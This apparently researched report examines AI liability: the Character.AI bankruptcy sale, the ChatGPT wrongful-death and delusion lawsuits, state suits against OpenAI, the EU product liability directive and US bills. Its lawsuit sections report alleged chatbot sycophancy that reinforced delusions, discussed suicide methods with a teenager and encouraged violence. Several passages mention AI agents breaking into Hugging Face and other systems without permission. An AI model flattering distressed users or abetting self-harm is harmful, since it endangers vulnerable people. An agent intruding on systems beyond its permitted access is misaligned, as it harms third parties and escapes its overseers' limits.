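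The sale could have included the accounts and conversations of the app's young users. Forty state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

The company announced the result of the auction on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A buyer called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, its brand and its AI models. Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's technology. Together, the bids are worth about 2% of Google's deal in 2024. Anyone with an unpaid claim against the company may have to share the proceeds with other creditors, which is one reason bankruptcy weakens liability.

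Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the app running and will receive adult users' accounts and chat histories, but no accounts or data belonging to users under 18. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

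## The ChatGPT injury lawsuits and the suits by American states

*Garcia* ended without a ruling on whether Character.AI was defective. A judge in San Francisco may now have to decide whether ChatGPT is, in a growing group of lawsuits by people who blame it for a relative's suicide or their own mental breakdown. Nine American states have also sued OpenAI, mainly for telling the public its products were safe.

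### Twelve cases before one judge

When people in different counties sue the same company over similar injuries, California's courts can move all the cases to one judge. The lawyers can then question each witness once and get a single ruling on each shared legal issue. Unlike members of a class action, the plaintiffs keep separate cases, and each has to prove that the product caused their own injury.

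San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, approved this arrangement for twelve cases, which now share the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases and the number JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported it, but the parents of Adam Raine, who had sued first, opposed it, perhaps because the order paused every case until a coordinating judge took over.

The plaintiffs' petition describes eight of the cases. Five are about suicides, including those of two boys aged 16 and 17. The other three plaintiffs are adults who say ChatGPT made them delusional. In his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), one of them, Jacob Irwin, describes delusions involving a theory of faster-than-light travel and says he spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities.

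All eight cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, and harm that occurred in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI skimped on safety testing and designed the model to make users dependent on it. They object to its memory for intimate details, its human mannerisms, its constant availability, the way it prolonged conversations, and its sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them whether or not they are right. Some of these features are hard to call defects on their own, since a crisis helpline also answers at any hour. The plaintiffs' argument is stronger when they describe the features' combined effect on someone already in distress.

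Four of the bereaved families also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against aiding suicide. Breaking a safety law can count as negligence, so the families might not have to prove carelessness in other ways. But the law covers only deliberate help, and it is unclear who would be acting deliberately when a chatbot replies.

The proceeding is at an early stage, and no court has yet decided whether GPT-4o was defective. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August and that the litigation now also names Microsoft as a defendant. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more people or families sued OpenAI on 14 October, and that the group behind those suits expects them to join the proceeding.

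### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and within months he was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI responded in court in November 2025. The table lists the family's main allegations with the company's answers, as reported in Insurance Journal (2025), MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), International Business Times UK's *Adam Raine* and OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025).

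| Raine's parents allege | OpenAI answers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's design led to his death | His full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it, and he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts going back several years |
| ChatGPT kept him talking when it should have sent him to get help | It directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
| ChatGPT drew him away from his family and urged him to hide his intentions from them | He told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted, and that they ignored him |
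| ChatGPT discussed methods with him and validated his plans | Any harm came from his "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other kinds of improper use |
| ChatGPT's messages show a product working as its makers intended | The complaint quotes selected parts of conversations that need more context |

Both sides rely on counts of messages. The complaint says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions by Raine, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's count of referrals, because a reply that recommends a helpline may also mention suicide. But a hundred referrals over seven months is few for someone who, by his parents' account, was having more than 300 chats a day by the end. The totals also don't show what ChatGPT wrote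 when he was in the most danger, which matters more.

The transcripts could settle some of this. OpenAI gave them to the court under seal and said in December 2025 that the family wanted to keep only some of them secret. Until outsiders can read the rest, they have only the excerpts that each side's lawyers selected.

Raine's history of suicidal thoughts helps OpenAI argue that something other than ChatGPT caused his death. But it also weakens the company's defence, because he had described that history to ChatGPT. OpenAI's system therefore had information that he was at high risk, and it continued talking to him.

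The family's most useful evidence on design may be OpenAI's written rules for its models. According to the complaint, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told it to give users who brought it up "a space" to feel "heard and understood", and never to change the subject or leave the conversation. The rules still prohibited encouraging self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations.

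Raine's parents say that his use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to over 300 in April. The timing suggests that the changes may have contributed, but his worsening state of mind could also explain the increase. His parents say OpenAI made the changes to keep people talking, but someone trying to prevent suicide might also have made them, thinking that a flat refusal is a bad response to a person asking for help.

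### Two tests for a defective design

A plaintiff in California can prove a design defect under either of two tests. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an article arguing for applying product liability to social media, describes both. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was available and what it would have cost.

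Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has worked out how to travel faster than light, and it praises his theory every day for a month while he stops sleeping. An ordinary user probably expects a chatbot to be polite and sometimes wrong, but not to reinforce a delusion for weeks, so the man has a reasonable argument under the first test.

The consumer expectations test suits Raine's parents better than the risk-benefit test, because few parents would expect a homework helper to discuss suicide methods with their son. OpenAI could reply that people have no settled expectations of a product so new, and that they use it for everything from recipes to companionship. California's courts also reserve the consumer expectations test for dangers that jurors can judge from everyday experience. A jury may need experts to explain why a language model flatters people, which would push the case towards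 the risk-benefit test.

The risk-benefit test concerns the benefit of an agreeable manner, not of ChatGPT as a whole. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and many presumably prefer a friendly chatbot to one that argues. A model that contradicted people more often would also sometimes contradict them when they were right. But the man with the theory would have lost little if the chatbot had stayed friendly while telling him his physics was wrong.

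Plaintiffs also have to address whether a safer design was possible. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that nobody programs a language model's individual replies, and quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. Plaintiffs may therefore be unable to identify a faulty part in a model the way they could in a heater.

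This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can measure how often a model flatters people and change its training or instructions without understanding every reply. A drug company can likewise test a pill's side effects without knowing exactly how it works. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The update came too late to have played a part in Raine's death two weeks earlier, but its withdrawal suggests that OpenAI could detect and reduce flattery.

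In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents about a teenager in distress, and in February 2026 it said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. California generally lets juries consider such later improvements in strict liability cases, though not as proof of negligence. The improvements show that other safeguards were feasible, but not that they would have saved anyone. OpenAI's earlier policy of refusing to discuss self-harm was also feasible, but it is less clear that it was safer.

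California's risk-benefit test gives plaintiffs a large advantage. Once they show that a design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### Winning on negligence: K.G.M. v. Meta

Both tests are part of product liability law, but OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review. Judge Conway took a contrary view of Character.AI, but her view does not bind a California court. If Schulman accepts OpenAI's description, the strict liability claims could fail before a jury hears them.

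*K.G.M. v. Meta* was a Californian case about whether social media had addicted and harmed a young user. The judge dismissed the product liability claims before trial because the court considered social media platforms to be services. The court also thought that neither test for a design defect would work, because everyone uses social media differently. It compared applying product liability law to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". The negligence claims went to trial, and in March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features.

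The objection about different uses applies at least as strongly to ChatGPT, which writes a new reply for every user. SCOCAblog answers that the tests should examine the design all users share, not the content each one sees. For a chatbot, that would mean its general tendency to agree with users. Other California judges have been more open to this approach. In *Neville v. Snap*, a case about drug sales on Snapchat, the court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims proceed.

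*K.G.M.* shows that plaintiffs can win a case about software's design even if they fail to establish that software is a product. But they need different evidence, because the alleged shortcuts in testing GPT-4o are central to a negligence claim and matter little under strict liability.

The ChatGPT plaintiffs may face less difficulty than K.G.M. did from Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Social media companies have often used it successfully. OpenAI could try the same defence, but its own model generates ChatGPT's replies, so they are harder to attribute to someone else.

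### What caused the injuries

Under any legal theory, the plaintiffs must show that ChatGPT helped cause each death or illness. In California, a defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm, but it need not be the only one. Earlier illness is therefore not a complete defence. If a chatbot makes someone's illness much worse, its maker can be liable for the worsening.

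Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Bipolar disorder can cause delusions by itself, so it is difficult to separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the illness. His lawyers would need to show that this episode was worse, or ended differently, because of what ChatGPT wrote.

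One of the October lawsuits avoids that difficulty. Mathias Habib died by suicide at 15 after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family and many other plaintiffs, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. If this is right, it removes the most obvious competing explanation, though not all of them, because teenagers can hide an illness from both their parents and the police.

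A maker generally has to guard against foreseeable misuse, so a chair should survive someone standing on it. OpenAI's claim that Raine's use was unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with its own rules for how ChatGPT should respond when users discuss suicide. OpenAI has a better argument about users who deliberately get around its safeguards. Even then, a jury could consider how easy that was, and could reduce the damages for the user's share of the blame instead of rejecting the claim.

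In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That would be about a million people a week, based on the more than 700 million weekly users OpenAI had claimed that August. The estimate bears on whether harm to users was foreseeable.

OpenAI's estimate is good evidence that suicidal users are common enough for the company to plan for, but almost no evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. In US government surveys, more than 1% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal ones. The estimate also depends on software that looks for signs of suicide risk in text, which misses some people and wrongly flags others. It does not measure how many of these users later harmed themselves. Because OpenAI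 published it six months after Raine's death, it cannot by itself prove what the company knew when he was alive.

To find out whether ChatGPT increases suicides, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who did not use it. Comparing all users with all non-users would mislead, because people already in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. OpenAI is best placed to investigate. It could compare users who happened to get more and less agreeable versions of a model, or look at what changed after it revised its rules on self-harm. If it has done such studies, the plaintiffs may be able to obtain them before trial.

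The lawsuits cannot substitute for this research because they include only people who came to harm. If ChatGPT has also talked some users out of suicide, it could have caused a particular death and still have had little effect on the overall suicide rate, or even lowered it. A jury has to decide only about the particular death, but legislators deciding how much priority to give this risk would also want to know the overall effect.

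### Harm to people who were not using ChatGPT

Some of the victims in these lawsuits were not the chatbot's users. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after weeks of conversations in which ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. First County Bank, acting for his mother's estate, sued in state court, and its case is one of the twelve in San Francisco. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

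OpenAI argued that the federal case should be dismissed or paused because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to do either on 13 April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he found that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims. The ruling was about which courts could hear the dispute, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

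Soelberg's estate has to explain why OpenAI should pay for the death of a man who had killed his mother. She did nothing wrong, but her estate has to persuade the court that OpenAI owed her a duty of care even though she was not its customer.

In a lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

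American law mostly favors OpenAI on whether it had a duty to warn potential victims, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. There are exceptions, such as California's rule that a therapist must act when a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person, but OpenAI can argue that it is not anyone's therapist and that no employee was reading the conversation.

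A duty to warn could also produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of every million users are planning violence, and an automated monitor flags all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police would receive about 10,000 false reports for every 10 real ones, and the company would expose the private conversations of thousands of innocent people.

But a victim could base a claim on what ChatGPT did instead of on OpenAI's failure to warn. A company that sells a car with defective brakes is liable to an injured pedestrian as well as to the driver. If a chatbot encourages a user to attack people, a victim can argue that the chatbot's design created the danger. Conway accepted a similar argument about foreseeable risk in *Garcia*, though the person harmed there was a user. The victim would still have to show that the chatbot made a real difference to the attacker's decision.

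OpenAI's position is weaker once somebody has told it about a danger, because blocking one account is a much smaller burden than watching everybody's conversations for threats. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports on a woman who sued because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. A judge in San Francisco kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs.

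### Why the states sued over claims of safety

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. The states had recently reached a large settlement with Meta, and many of their claims against OpenAI resemble those they made against Meta.

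The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful. Among the harms the states cite, Bernard and Hendrix list encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

These suits rely largely on consumer protection law. Florida's attorney general, for example, sued under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. Consumer protection laws usually cover services as well as products, so the states can avoid much of the dispute that defeated the product claims in *K.G.M.* The states also don't generally have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, because a false claim can be illegal even if it harms no one.

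The states instead have to identify what OpenAI told the public, show that it was false or misleading, and usually show that it would have mattered to an ordinary customer. They object to OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", but such vague praise is hard to disprove, and courts often treat it as ordinary sales talk. An age rating of 12 or 13 and over is more specific, and the states could challenge it by testing what the chatbot writes to children of that age.

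Individual tragedies are useful to the states' case mainly as illustrations, because a product with 900 million weekly users can be reasonably safe for nearly all of them and still play a part in some deaths. The states would do better to show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous replies and what OpenAI knew about it. Internal warnings could be particularly damaging, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite whistleblowers who say the company should have known of the dangers.

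A free-speech defence like the one in *Garcia* would also be weaker against the states, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and OpenAI itself made the safety claims.

States also typically seek different remedies from those in the injury lawsuits. They ask for fines and for orders that make a company change its behaviour, neither of which would compensate a family like the Raines for a death. But a court order to change ChatGPT could protect users who have not yet been harmed, without waiting for juries to decide each injury case.

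The complaints go beyond the harms that chatbots do to their users. As evidence that OpenAI's concern for safety was a façade, they cite its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, probably its 2023 promise to devote a fifth of that power to controlling AI far more capable than people. They also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents. The attack fits awkwardly into a consumer protection case because it harmed another technology company, not people who had bought ChatGPT after hearing that it was safe.

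## The EU's new product liability law and the American proposals

American courts disagree about whether an AI chatbot is a product, but the European Union has settled the question in legislation. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes software companies, including AI developers, strictly liable when defects in their products injure people. It covers products first sold in the EU after 9 December 2026. Members of the US Congress have also proposed AI liability laws.

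Supporters expect liability laws to compensate victims and make companies more careful. Whether companies become more careful depends on whether they expect to pay for the harm they cause. That expectation is realistic for some of the harms in the AI debate but almost impossible for extinction.

### Software as a product

The directive replaces one from 1985, which also imposed strict liability but left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the company's servers. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "a software-based service" would therefore give it little defence in a European court. The directive also covers free products if a company supplies them in the course of business.

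The directive does not treat information as a product, however, and gives the contents of e-books and media files as examples. European courts therefore face a distinction similar to the one Judge Conway drew in *Garcia*. A chatbot's reply is information, but the system that produced it is software, and a developer may argue that the reply alone caused the harm.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, which, according to the preamble, includes the predictable behaviour of children. OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT was "unforeseeable" would be hard to defend under that standard. Warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

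The preamble also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So in Europe, the fact that developers cannot predict what a language model will write is closer to a reason for liability than an excuse, though American defendants may offer it as one.

Under the old directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence for software the manufacturer still controls, including when the defect comes from an update or a missing security patch. Suppose a company never patches a known flaw in its heating controllers, and attackers use the flaw to turn off an elderly man's heating in January. If he is hospitalised with hypothermia, the company owes him full compensation even though the attackers caused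 the failure. If the company had released a patch and he had carelessly ignored it, a court could reduce or refuse compensation.

The directive makes neglecting software updates more expensive, though it does not require anyone to release them. The added expense matters more now that AI finds flaws much faster than maintainers fix them.

### Who pays, and for which harms

Liability falls first on the manufacturer, which can be the company that made the product or one that sells it under its own brand. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this includes businesses that sell AI agents under their own names. If the harm was caused by a defective component, such as an AI model licensed from another developer, the victim can demand full compensation from either the manufacturer or the component's supplier. The two companies can then argue over who should bear the cost.

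If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it back on the market becomes liable as its manufacturer, which could affect businesses that retrain an existing model for a new purpose. Companies cannot use their terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person.

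Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed and supplied outside any commercial activity. Volunteers like those who maintain curl are therefore unlikely to be liable, but a company that builds their code into its own product is liable for defects in that code. The exemption is less certain for a developer that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services, because a court could consider that a commercial activity.

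Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and things people use only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally

If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs while tidying a laptop, the family can claim the cost of recovering them, unless a backup restores everything for free.

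People cannot claim under the directive for purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination alone. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive does not change that. These exclusions seriously weaken a law meant to deal with the harms of digital products, because fraud mostly costs people money and biased software usually deprives them of opportunities.

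Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI, because only people can claim under it, not companies. Even a person injured by the attack might have had trouble, because OpenAI's agents were still being tested, and a developer can escape liability by proving that it had not yet marketed the product or put it into service.

### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. With AI, the developer holds most of the evidence of a defect. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

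The rule on complexity is probably the most important one for AI. If a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, even with the developer's documents, they only have to show that the defect or link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The preamble names machine learning as a source of such difficulty and adds that claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works internally.

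Developers can rebut any of these presumptions. They can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while they controlled the product. This will be hard to prove for a well-known problem such as flattery, but easier for a kind of failure that no researcher had described. Member states may remove this defence, and some may do so only for particular types of product.

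Victims generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### A poisonous mushroom under two legal systems

Suppose that in 2027 Ana, who lives in Lisbon, buys a new app that identifies wild mushrooms from photographs. An American company makes the app using an image-recognition model licensed from another developer. After an update, the app labels a death cap as edible. Ana eats it and needs a liver transplant. She misses six months of work, and a psychiatrist diagnoses her with post-traumatic stress disorder.

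Under the directive, Ana can claim for her medical costs, her lost income and the disorder. Her hospital records and a screenshot should make the claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure of the app's tests, including its error rates before and after the update. If the documents show that the new version confuses death caps with edible species, she has good evidence of a defect. The court will then presume causation, because one would expect that defect to cause poisoning.

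The company could argue that the label "edible" was information rather than a product. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column gave a reader harmful advice. But Ana's complaint is that the software misclassifies photographs, and that fault is easier to separate from the words on the screen. The company's better argument is that she was careless to eat a wild mushroom on the basis of an app's label, which could reduce her compensation.

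If Ana lived in the United States, state law would govern most of her claim, and she might first have to establish that the app was a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court in 1991 rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court treated the book's contents as ideas rather than a product, but suggested that software that fails at its intended task might be a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia* as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products, but the court in *K.G.M.* did not treat social media as a product.

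If Ana lost that argument, she would have to prove negligence, for example by showing that the company skipped a test before releasing the update. Even if she won it, many states would require her to show that a safer design was feasible, such as an app that refuses to answer whenever a deadly species is among the likely matches.

| Question | EU directive | Ordinary US law |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, though the company may say the label was information | Courts disagree |
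| Was the company careless? | Ana does not have to prove it | Ana must prove it for negligence, but not for strict liability |
| Was the app defective? | Ana must prove it, or show that it is likely if proof is excessively difficult | Ana must prove it, often by showing a safer design |
| Did the defect injure her? | The court presumes it if the injury is typical of the defect | Ana must prove it |
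| Can a disclaimer block the claim? | No | Sometimes |

American law is better for Ana in some respects. Once her case gets past a motion to dismiss, she can usually obtain more of the company's documents than a European court would order it to disclose. A jury can award large sums for suffering, plus punitive damages if the company behaved outrageously. The directive leaves compensation for suffering to national law and provides no punitive damages. But the app's terms may require private arbitration, in which case a jury might never hear the claim.

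### The transition, and the directive that the Commission withdrew

Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Governments often miss such deadlines. If one does, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

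The 1985 rules continue to apply to products that companies put on sale before the deadline, including today's chatbots, at least at first. But the law treats a substantially modified product as new. To count as substantial, a change must generally alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change or increase a hazard. Replacing a chatbot's underlying model could meet both conditions, and some of the first lawsuits will probably be about such replacements.

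In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

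The European Parliament argued over reviving it in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes at home people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. The surviving directive already covers exploding chargers and AI apps that injure their users, so the comparison is weaker support for her case than it seems. Her call for a law that covers testing and development was stronger. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, also reports that recent incidents with agents have intensified debate, including over harm done before a product's release.

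Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules. The Act lets regulators fine companies, but it gives victims no right to compensation. A person who loses a job because of biased software may still have a claim under discrimination law, but without the help with evidence that the withdrawn proposal would have offered.

### The American bills

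The closest American counterpart to the new directive is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. Their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system broadly enough to cover software that makes recommendations as well as chatbots. The bill would treat all such systems as products, so plaintiffs would no longer have to argue that point state by state.

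The law firm Barnes & Thornburg writes in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General would have four years to sue under the bill. It would apply to harms from before it became law, which the firm thinks could be unfair to defendants. Another firm, Leake & Andersson, explains in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that the bill would override only the state laws that conflict with it. Plaintiffs would usually have to show that a better design was possible, unless the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable".

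A deployer would be liable if it substantially altered or misused the system. Otherwise, a court could release the deployer from the case as long as the developer was solvent. This is sensible because it concentrates liability on the developer, which is best able to change the design, and keeps the deployer available if the developer cannot pay.

The AI LEAD Act was written for injured consumers, while the break-ins by AI agents led to different proposals. On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing on them. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley was planning a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham,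 2026) reported later on 1 October that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the bill.

Recklessness usually means ignoring a risk one knows about, so it is harder to prove than negligence. In the Hugging Face case, the two sides would argue over how much OpenAI's managers knew about the warning signs one of its teams had seen in May. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents did the damage. At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability for developers. He also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human criminals.

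One lawsuit is already testing those laws. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law the day before the hearing. The group is seeking a court order rather than money. The order would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

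On 7 October Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, so that others can comment before she introduces a bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the act would make it easier for third parties (people and organisations that, like Hugging Face, were not the agent's users) to sue developers over harm their agents cause. On the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

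The Trump administration also favours liability, but mainly as a substitute for new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for this, and that few precedents show whether the developer or the user pays for harm caused by a rogue AI agent. If they are right, relying on current law would leave many victims without a remedy for years while courts decide who is liable.

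Some legislators would rather reduce developers' liability. PYMNTS describes a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis that would protect developers from lawsuits when licensed professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish key details of how their models work. In theory, those details would let the professionals judge when to trust the AI.

If these bills don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will expire, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) suggests that Democrats would introduce many other AI bills if they won control. President Trump could still veto any bill the new Congress passes.

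### How liability changes a company's choices

Suppose an AI company faces a 5% chance each year of an accident that would do $100 million of damage. Better monitoring would cost $2 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. The monitoring would prevent an average of $4 million of damage a year, so society is better off if the company buys it. If victims bear the damage, the company saves $2 million a year by not buying the monitoring, but if the company has to pay for accidents, buying it saves the company an average of $2 million a year after the cost of the monitoring.

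American judges often use the same comparison to define negligence. Under a test from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. A company that bought the monitoring would not be negligent, so it would owe nothing for the accidents that still happened. Under strict liability it would pay for those too, about $1 million a year on average. It would then have a reason to look for precautions that no judge would think of requiring, and to withdraw a product that could not earn enough to cover the harm it still caused.

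All of this assumes that victims sue and win. If only one victim in four can trace the harm to the company and prove it, monitoring saves the company $1 million in damages and costs $2 million, so the company will not monitor. Liability works best when harms leave good records. ChatGPT conversations leave such records, as do most break-ins by agents, because developers log their tests. But someone fooled by a cloned voice on the telephone rarely learns whose software produced it.

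Liability also works better for harms that happen often, because courts get practice judging similar cases and companies can estimate how much a precaution would save. Both have little evidence to work from when a type of accident has never happened.

### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

A company cannot pay more than it has, so if the company in the example has only $30 million in assets, it will lose at most $30 million in an accident. Monitoring costs $2 million, but cutting the chance of that loss by four percentage points is worth only $1.2 million a year to the company. The company will skip the monitoring, even though the benefit to society is twice what the monitoring costs. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

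Bankruptcies such as Character Technologies' show that AI companies may be unable to compensate the people they harm. The EU directive lets member states set up schemes to pay the victims of insolvent companies. These schemes would help victims but do little to make companies more careful, unless each company contributed according to the risk it creates.

Compulsory liability insurance could do more. A fair premium for full cover of the $100 million accident would be about $5 million a year without the monitoring and $1 million with it. Even a company with few assets would then save money by buying the monitoring, provided the insurer could check that it was in use. Insurers could also keep the most reckless companies out of the market by refusing to cover them.

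AI liability is difficult to insure because insurers set premiums from past claims, and AI has produced few. Insurers also prefer risks that affect customers separately, as house fires mostly do. A flaw in a popular model could injure the customers of thousands of businesses on the same day, and one insurer might have covered many of those businesses. The directive does not require insurance, but the Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030.

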